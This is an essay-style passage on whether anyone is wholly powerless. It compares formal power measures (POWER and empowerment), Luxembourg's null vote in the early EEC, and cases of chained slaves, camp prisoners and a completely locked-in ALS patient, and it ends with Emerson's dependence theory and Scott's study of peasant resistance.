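On our panels, the woman presses a button and the room then stays at one temperature permanently. If that temperature has reward *r*, she collects γ*r* + γ²*r* + γ³*r* and so on, which adds up to γ*r*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *r*. She will choose the temperature with the highest reward among those she can bring about, so her POWER is the average of that highest reward.

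Suppose that the rewards are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If she can bring about *k* different temperatures, the probability that all *k* rewards are below some number *m* is *m*ᵏ. The probability that the highest is above *m* is therefore 1 − *m*ᵏ, and to get the average of the highest reward we add this up over all values of *m*:

∫₀¹ (1 − *m*ᵏ) d*m* = 1 − 1/(*k* + 1) = *k*/(*k* + 1).

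That gives 1/2 for the panel with one outcome, 2/3 for the panel with two and 4/5 for the panel with four. Each further outcome adds less than the one before, because a new temperature is less and less likely to beat the best one she already has.

Her score of 1/2 on the one-outcome panel doesn't depend on anything she does. The room stays cold regardless, and 1/2 is how much she would like a cold room on average if we knew nothing about her tastes. Barry would call that luck, since she gets it without trying. Subtracting 1/2 from each score leaves 0, 1/6 and 3/10, which are closer to what he meant by power.

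If every state's reward averages 1/2 across the possible goals, an agent's POWER is at least 1/2. An agent that followed the same plan whatever its goal would average 1/2 per step. An agent that picks the best plan for each goal does at least as well, and it does better if its plans lead to different states. POWER is therefore at this minimum only when none of the agent's choices affect which states it will be in.

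But the minimum is not a natural zero, because it depends on the scale we choose for the rewards. If they ran from 0 to 10, the lowest score would be 5. If they ran from −1 to 1, the three panels would score 0, 1/3 and 3/5. If they ran from −2 to −1, every score would be negative. The woman and her heating are the same on all these scales, just as the weather is the same whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

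Which goals we include matters more. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be shut down, an agent that has been shut down has as much POWER as possible. Conversely, if every goal in the range rewards a warm room and a cold one equally, the woman at the two-outcome panel scores no higher than at the one-outcome panel, because her extra option, though effective, doesn't help with any of those goals.

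How long an option lasts also affects the score. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it has to return after each visit. If later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones, the agent scores about 7/12. This is more than it would score if it could not leave, but less than the 2/3 it would score if it could also stay in the second state permanently.

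### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), wanted a quantity that any animal or robot could use to tell good situations from bad ones. They noticed that good situations tend to leave more options open. Players of the board game Othello, for instance, do better on average when they have more moves available. But they saw that counting actions was not enough, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results.

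Their solution comes from information theory, the mathematical study of how much information a signal can carry. Imagine that an agent tries to send a message to its own future self, using only its actions. It acts, some time passes, and it then tries to work out from what it senses which actions it took. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that could get through in this way. If *a* stands for an action, or a sequence of actions, and *x* for what the agent senses afterwards, then

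empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*x* | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*x* | *a*) / *p*(*x*)].

The sum runs over every action and every possible sensation, and gives the amount of information in bits. Taking the maximum over *p*(*a*) means we suppose the agent chooses its actions with the frequencies that transmit the most information.

On the one-outcome panel, the room is cold whichever button the woman presses. So *p*(*x* | *a*) and *p*(*x*) are the same, the logarithm of their ratio is 0, and her empowerment is 0 bits. On the four-outcome panel, each button produces a different temperature. If she presses all four equally often, each temperature has a probability of 1/4 overall but 1 given the button that produces it, so the sum comes to log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

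The two-outcome panel shows why we need the maximum. If she pressed its four buttons equally often, the room would be warm only a quarter of the time, and about 0.81 bits would get through. If she presses the "warm" button half of the time, the two temperatures are equally likely and 1 bit gets through. Having three cold buttons instead of one doesn't change this maximum, because Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect as a single action.

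| | One-outcome panel | Two-outcome panel | Four-outcome panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buttons | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Achievable lotteries | cold for certain | all mixtures of cold and warm | all mixtures of the four temperatures |
| Average over sets of outcomes | 1/2 | 3/4 | 15/16 |
| POWER (rewards from 0 to 1) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Empowerment falls gradually as the agent's control becomes less reliable. Suppose a panel has one button for cold and one for warm, but a fault swaps their effects 10 per cent of the time. The woman's empowerment is then about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the fault occurs half the time, her empowerment is 0, because the temperature no longer depends on which button she presses.

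Unlike POWER, empowerment has a zero that does not depend on the choice of scale. It is 0 exactly when *p*(*x* | *a*) is the same for every action, so that nothing the agent does changes the probability of anything it will sense. This is very close to having no effective option, except that empowerment counts only effects the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately, and give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that you are able to make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know that you have this control, and it adds nothing to your empowerment. A later introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), describes the measure as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

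So an agent with zero empowerment can still have power over things it never perceives. If the woman's panel controls the heating in the flat next door, and she never meets the neighbours, her empowerment is zero even though she decides whether they have heat. Similarly, a woman who writes a will has power over who gets her house, though she won't be there to see it. It also matters when we check, because the basic version of the measure covers only what the agent senses after a fixed number of steps. If the boiler takes an hour to respond and we check after ten minutes, the woman will seem to have no control over it.

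Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives more intuitive results than empowerment in some situations. POWER has an obvious advantage in cases like the neighbours' heating, because the rewards depend on the state of the world even if the agent does not notice it. Empowerment has the advantage that we do not have to decide which goals to include.

### Luxembourg's vote

Power scores of zero also occur in real voting systems. The six countries that founded the European Economic Community took many decisions by weighted voting in its Council of Ministers. Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Where the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, a measure needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

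Luxembourg's single vote could never decide the result under this rule. It would matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, one short of the 12 needed. Each of the other countries had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11.

Game theorists call such a voter a *null player*. One common measure of voting power, the Penrose-Banzhaf index, is the share of all possible combinations of the other voters' choices in which a given voter would be decisive. Five other countries can split into supporters and opponents in 32 ways. Belgium, with two votes, was decisive in 6 of them, while Luxembourg was decisive in none, so Luxembourg's index was 0. The Luxembourg minister had a real choice in the sense that he could raise his hand or keep it down, but he had no power over whether the measure passed.

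Every winning coalition that included Luxembourg would also have won without it. Its position was therefore worse than that of the tenants whose forty signatures move the landlord, since each tenant belongs to a group that would fail without her.

Having no power is different from having no effect on one occasion. If all the other countries were in favour of a measure, Germany could not stop it by voting against, because their 13 votes were enough to pass it. But Germany's vote would have made a difference if some of the others had voted differently, whereas Luxembourg's vote could not have changed the result however the others voted.

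The treaty had a second rule for cases in which the Council did not need a Commission proposal. A measure then required 12 votes from at least four countries. Under this rule, Luxembourg could decide the result in only one of the 32 combinations of the other five countries' votes. If Germany, France and Italy voted for a measure and Belgium and the Netherlands voted against it, the measure had its 12 votes but only three supporters, so Luxembourg could make it pass by joining them. No other group of three countries had 12 votes. The second rule therefore gave Luxembourg some power over the outcome, although it still had only one vote.

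*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) makes a good case that textbooks exaggerate when they call Luxembourg a null player from 1958 to 1972. Every member had a veto until the end of 1965, and the treaty still required unanimity for some decisions after that. Standard voting indices also assume that countries vote independently, but Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had long worked together. If they had agreed among themselves by majority and then voted as a bloc, each would have had an index of 0.1875. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the talks that ended the crisis and proposed the compromise.

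The arithmetic still holds, but Luxembourg's zero applied only to one outcome, one kind of decision and one way of influencing it, the vote. A minister whose vote cannot matter may still change the result by what he says to other ministers beforehand.

### What the lowest score means

On any of these measures, the score depends on which outcomes we include. If the only outcomes are "the proposal passes" and "the proposal fails", Luxembourg's vote leaves it with a single lottery, zero empowerment and the lowest possible POWER. If we also include what the minutes record, or what the French foreign minister thinks of Luxembourg, it scores higher. So does the woman at the one-outcome panel if we count the position of her finger as an outcome. To be wholly powerless, an agent would have to get the lowest score however many outcomes we added.

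The score can also depend on whose probabilities we use. Someone who knows which of the tenant's two sealed envelopes contains the old rent would say she has two lotteries, because each envelope is certain to give her a different rent. By her own probabilities she has only one, because either envelope gives her an even chance of each rent. If she could hold the envelopes up to the light first, she could get whichever rent she wanted. Tarsney makes the general point that free information can add to an agent's lotteries but never removes any.

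POWER and empowerment, as originally defined, do not account for an agent's ignorance of which actions would work. POWER depends on the best plan, whether or not the agent could find it, although Turner and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix. Empowerment requires the agent to perceive results afterwards but not to predict them. The tenant who did not know the new door code has 1 bit of empowerment over the door because she could see whether it opened, even though she cannot get in. If Parietti is right that people have power only over what they know they can do, these scores are sometimes too high.

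A zero therefore means something different in each case. When we count options, the lowest score means a person has no choice to make, but a high score does not mean her choices matter. In Tarsney's framework, zero means the agent cannot change the probability of any outcome on the list. The lowest POWER means the agent's choices do nothing for any of the goals under consideration, and the number assigned to it is a convention. Zero empowerment means the agent cannot affect anything it will later sense. Tarsney's version fits the ubiquity claim best, because having only one lottery over all possible outcomes is the same as being incapacitated.

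It would be very hard to show by observation that a living person had no power, because however long we watched, a very small effect would look the same as none. We can be certain that Luxembourg's vote had no power only because the treaty laid down the rules and we can check all 32 combinations. Nobody has a complete list of the outcomes a person might affect, so to show that someone is wholly powerless, we would need to know what has taken away her ability to affect anything.

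## Are people in chains, in camps or fully paralysed wholly powerless?

Chains, starvation and disease can each take away a person's ability to affect things, but often leave more of it than you would expect. Chains are the simplest case, though the best-known remark about them is easy to misread.

### A man in chains

The French philosopher Michel Foucault, in *The Subject and Power* (1983), wrote that slavery "is not a power relationship when man is in chains". His claim is about the master's power over the slave, not about whether the slave has any. Foucault used "power" for a relation in which one person's actions shape what another person may do. An overseer who promises a whipping for a half-empty basket exercises power in this sense, because the slave still decides how fast to pick. A chain, however, holds the slave's ankle whatever he decides. Foucault called this a physical relationship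 of constraint and grouped it with violence, which acts on bodies and not on actions. A master who controls a slave only by chaining him therefore has no power relation with him in Foucault's sense.

Foucault denied that there is a relation of power when a slave is in chains, but he left open what the slave can do. In the same essay he distinguished relations of power from another kind of power, "capacity", which is the ability to change, use or destroy things and comes from a person's body or tools. Capacity is a form of power-to, and a man in chains usually has some.

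How much power a chained man has depends on the chain. Men shackled together at the ankle can walk slowly, drop what they are carrying and talk to each other. A man shackled to a wall can still shout or refuse to eat. Enslaved Africans on the Atlantic slave ships refused food often enough that some crews carried a metal instrument, the *speculum oris*, for forcing their jaws open. The crews carried it because the refusals mattered to them, and with it they could take that option away too.

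Foucault's often-quoted claim that power "is exercised only over free subjects" means that if A exercises power over B, B must have more than one way to respond. It does not imply that everyone has some freedom left, because it does not apply to people whom others simply overpower. Foucault thought that violence could close off every possibility, and that a struggle could end by reducing one side to "total impotence", when victory replaces power.

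Foucault returned to the subject in January 1984, in the interview *The Ethics of the Concern for Self as a Practice of Freedom*. He said that even when one side seems to have "total power" over the other, it can exercise that power only as long as the other person can still kill himself, leap out of the window or kill the person in power. He also listed flight and deception among the forms of resistance. He was speaking about power relations in general, not specifically about master and slave. Just before, he had said that if one person became another's "thing", open to limitless violence, no relation of power would exist between them. A slave in chains may be in that position. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, quotes another translation of the passage, which lists the same three options. He takes the freedom Foucault had in mind to be the ability to act otherwise, at least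 to some extent.

All three options are effective in the formal sense. A slave who kills himself deprives his master of his labour and his price, and one who kills his master takes even more from him. But a man who can reach the window has options that a man chained hand and foot does not. Anyone who uses the first option also gives up everything else he might have done, so we need to ask whether such an option still counts as power.

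### Your money or your life

In *Soziologie* (1908), the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that subordination hardly ever removes all of a person's freedom. He thought that when we say we had no choice, we usually mean that refusing would have had consequences we never considered accepting. In his view, only direct physical force destroys the subordinate's freedom. Under any other pressure, including a cruel tyrant's threats, the person can still refuse and face the consequences. Foucault later made roughly the same distinction between physically restraining people with chains and coercing them with a whip.

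Take a robber who points a pistol at a man and demands his wallet. Let *p* be the probability that the robber will shoot if the man refuses, and assume that he will take the wallet if he does. Then

P(the man keeps his wallet | he refuses) = 1 − *p*,

while the probability that he keeps it if he hands it over is 0. As long as there is some chance that the robber is bluffing, refusing is an effective option. If the robber is certain to shoot, the man has no power over who gets the wallet, because refusing would lose him both his life and his money. He can still decide whether the robber has to fire a shot that may wake the street.

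A bank manager who alone knows the combination of a safe is in a different position. She can be certain of keeping a robber from the money by refusing to reveal the combination, because the safe stays shut even if he kills her.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Measurement of Social Power, Opportunity Costs, and the Theory of Two-Person Bargaining Games* (1962) that an account of A's power over B is incomplete without two costs: what A has to give up to influence B, and what B would have to give up by refusing. If two candidates win equal majorities in similar constituencies, but one has to spend far more to do it, they do not have equal power over their voters. The robber's power over the manager costs him little, since he only has to point a pistol, and it is strong, since she would lose everything by refusing. Alvin Goldman, in *Toward a Theory of Social Power* (1972), also argued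 that if two people can bring about the same outcome, the one who can do so at less cost has more power over it. On this view, the manager has some power to keep the safe shut, but not much.

The harm someone faces for refusing can increase by small steps, from a bruise to a broken arm to death, and it is hard to see at which step the ability to refuse would become an inability. Some people do refuse and die for it, and we admire them because they could have given in and didn't. This is a problem for the objection that an option nobody would reasonably take is not a real option, and that the manager has no power at all. Thompson made a similar complaint about Giddens's workers, who could always refuse the only job available.

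The criminal law also distinguishes being under threat from being unable to act otherwise. English courts accept duress as a defence to many crimes, but in *R v Howe* (1987) the House of Lords confirmed that it is no defence to murder. Someone who kills an innocent person to save his own life is guilty, but someone whose hand another man forced onto the trigger would not be. This rule makes sense only if the threatened person could have refused. Severe consequences for refusing therefore seem to reduce a person's power rather than remove it.

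How bad it would be to refuse also depends on the person being threatened. A manager who knows she has a week to live may not care much about the pistol. The robber then has less power over her, even though he and the pistol are the same.

### Judgement and the attempt to escape

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, built his way of life around the power of choice. In the *Discourses* he imagines a tyrant threatening to chain him, and replies that the tyrant can chain his leg, but not even Zeus can overcome his power of choice. The Stoics held that things first appear to us in a certain way, and that we then either accept the appearance, which they called *assent*, or reject it. A prisoner's cell may appear to him to be a disaster, but only he can assent to that appearance.

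Epictetus did not think this gave a prisoner any control over the prison. In another interview, *On the Genealogy of Ethics*, Foucault describes one of Epictetus's exercises. The student walks through the streets in the morning and asks of each thing he meets whether he can master it. If he meets a consul, the answer is no, so he has nothing to do. Epictetus first gave up any claim to outward power and then looked for what was left.

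Critics reply that control of one's judgement is not power over the world, since a prisoner who stops minding his cell is still locked in it. Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), called this kind of detachment a retreat to the inner citadel. He argued that if people were free whenever they could do what they wanted, a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want less. Likewise, the tenant does not gain power over her rent by learning not to care about it.

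This is a good reason to distinguish inner power from outward power, but it does not show that inner power is nothing. Someone who can calm himself after years of panic has regained an ability, just like the stroke patient who can bend a finger again.

People may have less control over their judgements than Epictetus thought. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, points out that we usually cannot choose what to believe, feel or desire the way we can choose to move an arm. He thinks these states do respond to our judgement about what we have reason to believe or want. But a prisoner with excellent reasons to think his cell is terrible may be unable to think anything else.

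A prisoner's inner control can have outward effects when his jailer needs his cooperation. Foucault notes that Epictetus and Seneca recommended going without food for two or three days at a time, so that hunger in prison would be easier to bear. A man who has trained this way suffers less if he goes hungry for refusing to name his friends, so in Harsanyi's terms the jailer has less power over him. The training doesn't reduce the power of a jailer who only wants to keep him locked up.

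In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that it would be absurd to call a prisoner free to leave, and trivial to call him free to wish that he could. Sartre wanted freedom to involve more than attitudes, so he held that the prisoner is always free to *try* to escape, which means he has to begin doing something. But he separated freedom from success, so a prisoner whose every attempt would fail is as free as one who could easily escape. Power, however, depends on what the attempt can change. If scratching at the mortar raises a prisoner's chance of escape even slightly, he has some power over whether he gets out. If it doesn't, he may still have the power to make the guards search his cell. If he cannot do even that, Sartre's freedom gives him no outward power.

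### The camps

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist whom the Germans deported to Auschwitz in 1944, met a fellow prisoner there who reasoned a little like Epictetus. In *If This Is a Man* (1947), Levi calls him Steinlauf and describes him as a former sergeant in the Austro-Hungarian army. Steinlauf washed every day in dirty water, without soap, and dried himself on his jacket. He told Levi that prisoners had lost every right and would almost certainly die, but still had one power, "the power to refuse our consent", which he used by washing. Levi respected this but did not find it enough for himself.

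Some prisoners could act with more outward effect. They traded bread for shirts, and those whom the SS made foremen or clerks could decide who got lighter work. Prisoners revolted at Treblinka and Sobibor in 1943, as did the men forced to work at the Auschwitz crematoria in October 1944. Most of those who took part died, but hundreds broke out of Treblinka and Sobibor, and some of them survived the war. So even in the death camps, some people had options that could change a great deal, though they had little chance of success and would probably die trying.

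The German sociologist Wolfgang Sofsky nevertheless argued in *The Order of Terror* (1993) that the concentration camps exercised "absolute power", which differed in kind from ordinary coercion. A robber or a tyrant wants people to do something, so he has to leave them able to do it and treat them better if they obey than if they refuse. SS guards beat and killed prisoners who had followed every order, so prisoners could not make themselves safe by submitting. If a prisoner is as likely to be beaten when he obeys as when he refuses, his choice has no effect on whether he is beaten.

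No guard could control every outcome at once, since a prisoner could still give his bread to a friend. Hunger and exhaustion could take away more of a prisoner's power than a guard could. Prisoners used the word *Muselmänner* for those in the last stage of starvation. Levi describes them as marching and working in silence, too tired to understand their own deaths. Other survivors remembered men who hardly reacted when someone spoke to them or hit them. Such a man may not even have been able to choose suicide, which Foucault treated as the last option. In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), Levi wrote that suicide had been rare in the camps, partly because it is a deliberate act and people living like animals seldom act deliberately.

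These prisoners were awake, and their movements still had effects. If one had stopped walking, the column would have had to go round him. But an effective option has to be something a person can choose, and a man who no longer responds to bread or blows may be no more able to respond to reasons than a patient under anaesthetic. If so, he is incapacitated even though he is awake and walking.

It is hard to know how many prisoners this was true of, or for how long. Most descriptions come from people who saw the condition in others, often while trying not to end up in the same state. In 1987 Zdzisław Ryn and Stanisław Kłodziński published accounts by survivors who had been *Muselmänner* themselves and had recovered. They remembered the condition, so they had been aware of at least part of it. Perhaps some of them could still choose, though those around them could not see it.

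### Complete paralysis

Paralysis can do the opposite, leaving someone able to think clearly but unable to move. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Many patients who are on a ventilator and can no longer speak can still pick out letters by moving their eyes. Doctors call this the locked-in state. In the *completely* locked-in state, patients have lost reliable control of their eyes as well. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) note in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* that these patients cannot communicate at all, which makes it impossible even to detect whether they are conscious.

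We know something about one such patient because of a brain implant. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, 2024) describes a man diagnosed with ALS in August 2015. He used an eye-tracker for a year, until he could no longer hold his gaze steady. For the next seven months, his family held up a transparent board of coloured letters and watched his eyes from behind it. After that, electrodes near his eyes picked up small sideways movements, which meant "yes". He produced meaningful sentences in five of nine attempts with this system, but his eye muscles kept weakening, and he last used it successfully in February 2019.

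In March 2019, with the family's legal consent, surgeons placed two small grids of 64 electrodes each in the parts of a completely locked-in man's brain that control movement (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022, *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*). The researchers first asked him to try to move his eyes, and then to try or imagine moving his hand, tongue or feet, but found no consistent signal they could use. On day 86 they instead played him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing rate of a few of his neurons, and asked him to match a target tone. He changed the pitch at the first attempt. By day 98 he could match the target, and from day 106 he could select letters.

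To spell, he listened to a synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and raised the tone for "yes" or lowered it for "no", usually holding it there for half a second. The researchers began by asking him to copy words, and over the first three days he correctly spelled his name, his son's and his wife's. In the practice rounds just before spelling sessions, he got 86.6 per cent of 5,700 trials right, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

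The results cover days 106 to 462, and the team held sessions on 135 of them. On 28 of those 135 days he did not do well enough during practice to try spelling. He tried on the other 107 and produced intelligible text on 44, according to three people who rated it independently. On those 44 days he wrote 5,747 characters in 5,338 minutes, or 1.08 a minute. Silvoni and colleagues put the average for ALS patients copying text with an eye-tracker at more than 23 a minute.

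He used these letters to ask for his head to be higher when visitors came, for socks but no shirt at night, for goulash soup through his feeding tube, and to hear an album by the band Tool. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him and asked whether they could watch a Disney film together. He could help bring about these ordinary outcomes, but only through people willing to read his messages and act on them. He also needed someone to connect the equipment, and on day 461 he asked the researchers why they couldn't leave the system on.

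It is harder to say what he could do between February and June 2019, when he had no working means of communication. He could hear, and after the operation he could follow instructions. He could presumably also choose, to some extent, whether to think about his son or the music he liked. These choices must have changed his brain activity in some way, but before the operation nothing detected that activity and turned it into anything else. As far as anyone could tell, his choices could not affect anything outside his own body.

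The operation did not change this at once. For almost three months he had electrodes in his brain and some control over the neurons next to them, but neither he nor the researchers knew how to use it. He needed the tone, which let him hear what he was doing. Until he had it, he was much like the person in Klyubin and colleagues' neurosurgeon example, whose control over a neuron adds nothing to their empowerment. With the tone, he conveyed about 5.2 bits of information a minute in his intelligible sessions.

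Some researchers had doubted that anyone in this state would still have anything to say. According to a hypothesis that Silvoni and colleagues call the "extinction of goal-directed thinking", people stop forming intentions when they no longer see them take effect, so a patient who was completely paralysed for long enough would stop planning and wanting things altogether. Completely locked-in patients would then have no options, not even inner ones. Silvoni and colleagues argue that this patient is evidence against the hypothesis, because he learned a new way to communicate after losing all the old ones.

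He is only one patient, though. Their paper uses no new data, and Niels Birbaumer is an author of both studies. The patient had gone without reliable communication for only about four months, so his case tells us little about someone who has gone without it for years. It does show that complete paralysis need not end a person's thinking and planning straight away.

Other implants have since done much better. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, recorded from 256 electrodes while a man with ALS tried to speak, and turned the signals into words with 97.5 per cent accuracy. But as Silvoni and colleagues point out, he could still move his eyes and neck. We can't tell from his results whether such a device would work for someone who is completely locked in.

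### Getting your way by doing nothing

The spelling patient had to work for about two hours to ask for a few things, but some people get what they want without asking. In Abizadeh's main example, a mafia godfather's henchmen learn that a police officer is building a case against him. They know what he would want, so they kill the officer without telling him. The godfather has done nothing and does not know there was a threat. Yet he seems more powerful than a boss who has to plead with his men and check every detail himself.

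Abizadeh calls this *elicitory power*, a passive kind of power by which people get outcomes they favour without acting. If it exists, power does not require the ability to act, so even an incapacitated person might have some.

Barry and Dowding would call much of this luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying. Barry contrasted luck with *decisiveness*, which is how much trying raises that probability. If the henchmen are so devoted that the officer will die whatever the godfather does, the godfather's luck is close to 1, and trying can add almost nothing. In one of the examples Lukes and Haglund use to explain Barry's view, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but no more powerful, if Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely.

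Barry and Dowding could each count some godfathers as powerful rather than merely lucky. Barry also asked how much opposition a person could overcome. Dowding proposed that powerful people can respond when someone challenges their interests, while merely lucky people cannot. This test distinguishes among the godfathers Abizadeh describes. One would kill any henchman who failed him, so he can respond. Another is a figurehead who cannot punish anyone, but his men need him in order to coordinate against rival gangs. A third is old and bedridden, and his men serve him because they can no longer imagine doing anything else. He could do nothing if they turned against him, so by Dowding's test he is merely lucky.

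Abizadeh thinks the old man has power because what happens depends on what he wants. If he wanted the officer alive, his men would sense it and leave the officer alone. Abizadeh contrasts him with a woman who has clean water from a system that will run for the rest of her life without maintenance. She gets what she wants, but if she wanted kombucha instead, water would still come out of the tap, so she benefits without having power over what she gets. This distinction is reasonable and has a practical use. Someone who wanted to change what the gang did could try to change the old man's mind, but changing the woman's mind would not change what comes out of her tap.

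Abizadeh's argument is weaker when he extends it to people whose wishes have no effect. He describes a small business owner who cannot move away but gets low taxes because the government fears that hundreds of other owners will leave. Abizadeh credits him with power because, if changed conditions led owners to prefer higher taxes and better schools, the government would follow. But if this man alone came to prefer better schools, his taxes would stay the same. He seems to be in the same position as Mexico. The mobile owners are different, and Lukes and Haglund make a fair point against Dowding that capitalists can constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business.

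In most of these cases, the person who does nothing could have done something. If the old godfather can whisper "leave the police alone this month", then keeping quiet is an effective option, because the officer is more likely to die if the godfather keeps quiet than if he whispers. We can therefore say that the godfather has power without introducing a passive kind of power.

For a purely passive case, we have to imagine him completely locked in. His men go on guessing what he wants from what they remember of him. If he changes his mind and wants the officer to live, they cannot find out, so their actions no longer depend on what he wants now. The same could have happened to the spelling patient. His family may have kept his head at the right height out of habit, but they could not have known on which day he would rather have curry than goulash. This kind of passive power therefore requires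 that other people can detect a person's wishes. A prophet whose followers read her moods in her face might have it, even if she never means to show them anything. But she does not exercise this power by choice, and having it would not give her an effective option.

### What is left in each case

| What the person has left | Examples | What the person can change by choice |
|---|---|---|
| No options | A patient under anaesthetic; a starving prisoner who no longer responds to anything | Nothing |
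| Options without outward effect | A conscious, completely locked-in patient with no working device | Their own thoughts and perhaps their attitudes |
| Options at ruinous cost | The bank manager; a slave who can reach the window; the rebels at Sobibor | Sometimes a great deal, but usually only once |
| Usable options | Shackled men who can slow their work; the spelling patient on a good day; a godfather who can still whisper | Anything from the position of a pillow to whether a man lives |

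People can move between these rows, and the spelling patient did so more than once. Even after he had learned to spell, he could not do it on some days.

The second row matters most for the ubiquity claim. If a change in one's own thoughts counts as an outcome, a conscious patient with no means of communication has a little power, and the claim holds for him. He is a counterexample if only changes outside the body count, because he can think but cannot change anything outside his body. At least one man seems to have been in this condition from February to June 2019.

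## What does it matter that subordinates keep some power?

Few people in weak positions are as cut off as the spelling patient was before his operation. Most of them can move, talk and work, and the people above them usually need them to. Giddens argued that any lasting relation in which one side depends on the other gives the weaker side some resources for influencing what the stronger side does. He called this the *dialectic of control*.

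This goes further than the ubiquity claim, because it credits subordinates with power *over* their superiors. It is easy to see why he believed it. A farmer who must harvest his crop before it rains can shout at his pickers, but both he and they know that he depends on how fast they pick.

This may not be true of every such relation. A tenant depends on her landlord for a home, but nothing she does affects him if he leaves everything to a letting agency. Giddens could reply that the landlord depends on tenants in general and would soon notice if they all left. That gives the tenants some collective power over him, but it gives her none on her own. Giddens himself adds that subordinates' ability to use their resources varies greatly between settings. A formula that a sociologist published two decades earlier helps explain why.

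### Who needs whom

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, started from what people want from each other. How far A depends on B, he proposed, goes up with how much A wants something that B can help A get, and goes down with how easily A could get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Emerson set it equal to B's dependence on A:

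Pab = Dba.

The same holds in the other direction, so Pba = Dab. If each side depends on the other, each has some power over the other, though the amounts may be very different.

Suppose that a printing firm has old presses that only one technician knows how to repair. If she left, the firm would take twelve weeks to replace her and would lose £1,000 of business a week in the meantime, so we can put its dependence on her at £12,000. She could find a similar job in three weeks, and would lose £700 a week in wages until then, which puts her dependence on the firm at £2,100. In principle, she could get the firm to accept anything that would cost it less than £12,000, such as a pay rise. The firm could get her to accept anything that she would pay less than £2,100 to avoid. Emerson calls the difference a *power advantage*, and here she has an advantage of £9,900. (He left open exactly how wants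 and alternatives combine, so these sums only illustrate the idea.)

The firm then buys new presses that any technician can service, so it could now replace her in a week for £1,000. Her skill and her need for wages have not changed, but the firm now has the advantage, by £1,100. This is why Emerson insisted that power over others is a property of a relation and not of a person.

Her power over the firm has fallen by eleven-twelfths, but it is not zero. It would be zero if the firm could replace her immediately and at no cost, as the landlord's agency replaces tenants. Emerson wrote only that social relations "commonly" involve mutual dependence, so his formula allows exceptions to the dialectic of control.

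Richard Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, and listed four ways they become more equal. The weaker side can want less, as Epictetus recommended, or find what it wants elsewhere. It can flatter the stronger side until the stronger side comes to value the flattery. Or the weaker side's members can join together, so that the stronger side can no longer play one off against another.

Emerson contrasted all four with *cost reduction*, in which the weaker side changes its values so that obeying hurts less, but the inequality remains. He suggested that this might explain why members of low castes sometimes seem to submit without pain. If he was right, we cannot tell from people's calm whether they have made the relationship more equal or only got used to it. We have to observe what subordinates do with the power they have.

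### A rice village

The political scientist James Scott researched *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) by living in a rice-growing village he called Sedaka, in the Malaysian state of Kedah. Lahusen describes the book as the product of two years of fieldwork, while Yee's 1994 review, also titled *Weapons of the Weak*, puts the fieldwork at fourteen months. The village had about seventy households, so Scott could get to know most of them and hear what poor villagers said when the rich were not listening.

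Irrigation had recently allowed farmers to grow two crops a year instead of one, which at first meant more work for everybody. Then combine harvesters took over most of the cutting and threshing that poor families had lived on. In Emerson's terms, the larger farmers had found an alternative to their labourers.

The poor did not riot. Scott lists other ways that they and people like them resist, including working slowly, pretending to obey or not to understand, petty theft, slander, arson and sabotage. In Sedaka, sacks of rice disappeared at night, and threshers left grain on the stalks for their relatives to collect. Around the district, people put sand in the combines' fuel tanks. The women who transplanted the seedlings let it be known that they would rather not plant for farmers who had hired a combine. They backed down when the farmers brought in labourers from outside, which was easier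 because they had never called this a strike.

The combines stayed, but the villagers did better against the official Islamic tithe on rice, which they avoided by under-reporting their harvests or handing over damp and dirty grain. The authorities collected only a small part of what was due, and no one had to organise a protest. Scott warned against romanticising this kind of resistance. In a passage that Thought Provokers' *Revisiting Scott's (1985) Weapons of the Weak* quotes, he says it is unlikely to have more than a marginal effect on exploitation.

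Scott argues in a later essay that acts like stealing rice to feed one's children are political, and even a form of collective action, although nobody announces them. Critics can reasonably ask how he tells resistance from ordinary theft, but the answer matters little for whether a man who steals rice has power, because he has changed who eats it whatever his motive.

A later collection, *Everyday Forms of Peasant Resistance*, applies Scott's ideas to seven more countries, from Poland to Zimbabwe. It describes open collective defiance as usually suicidal for subordinates. Its contributors set out to study quiet resistance, so their cases are better evidence that such resistance is widespread than that it usually works.

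### A mining valley

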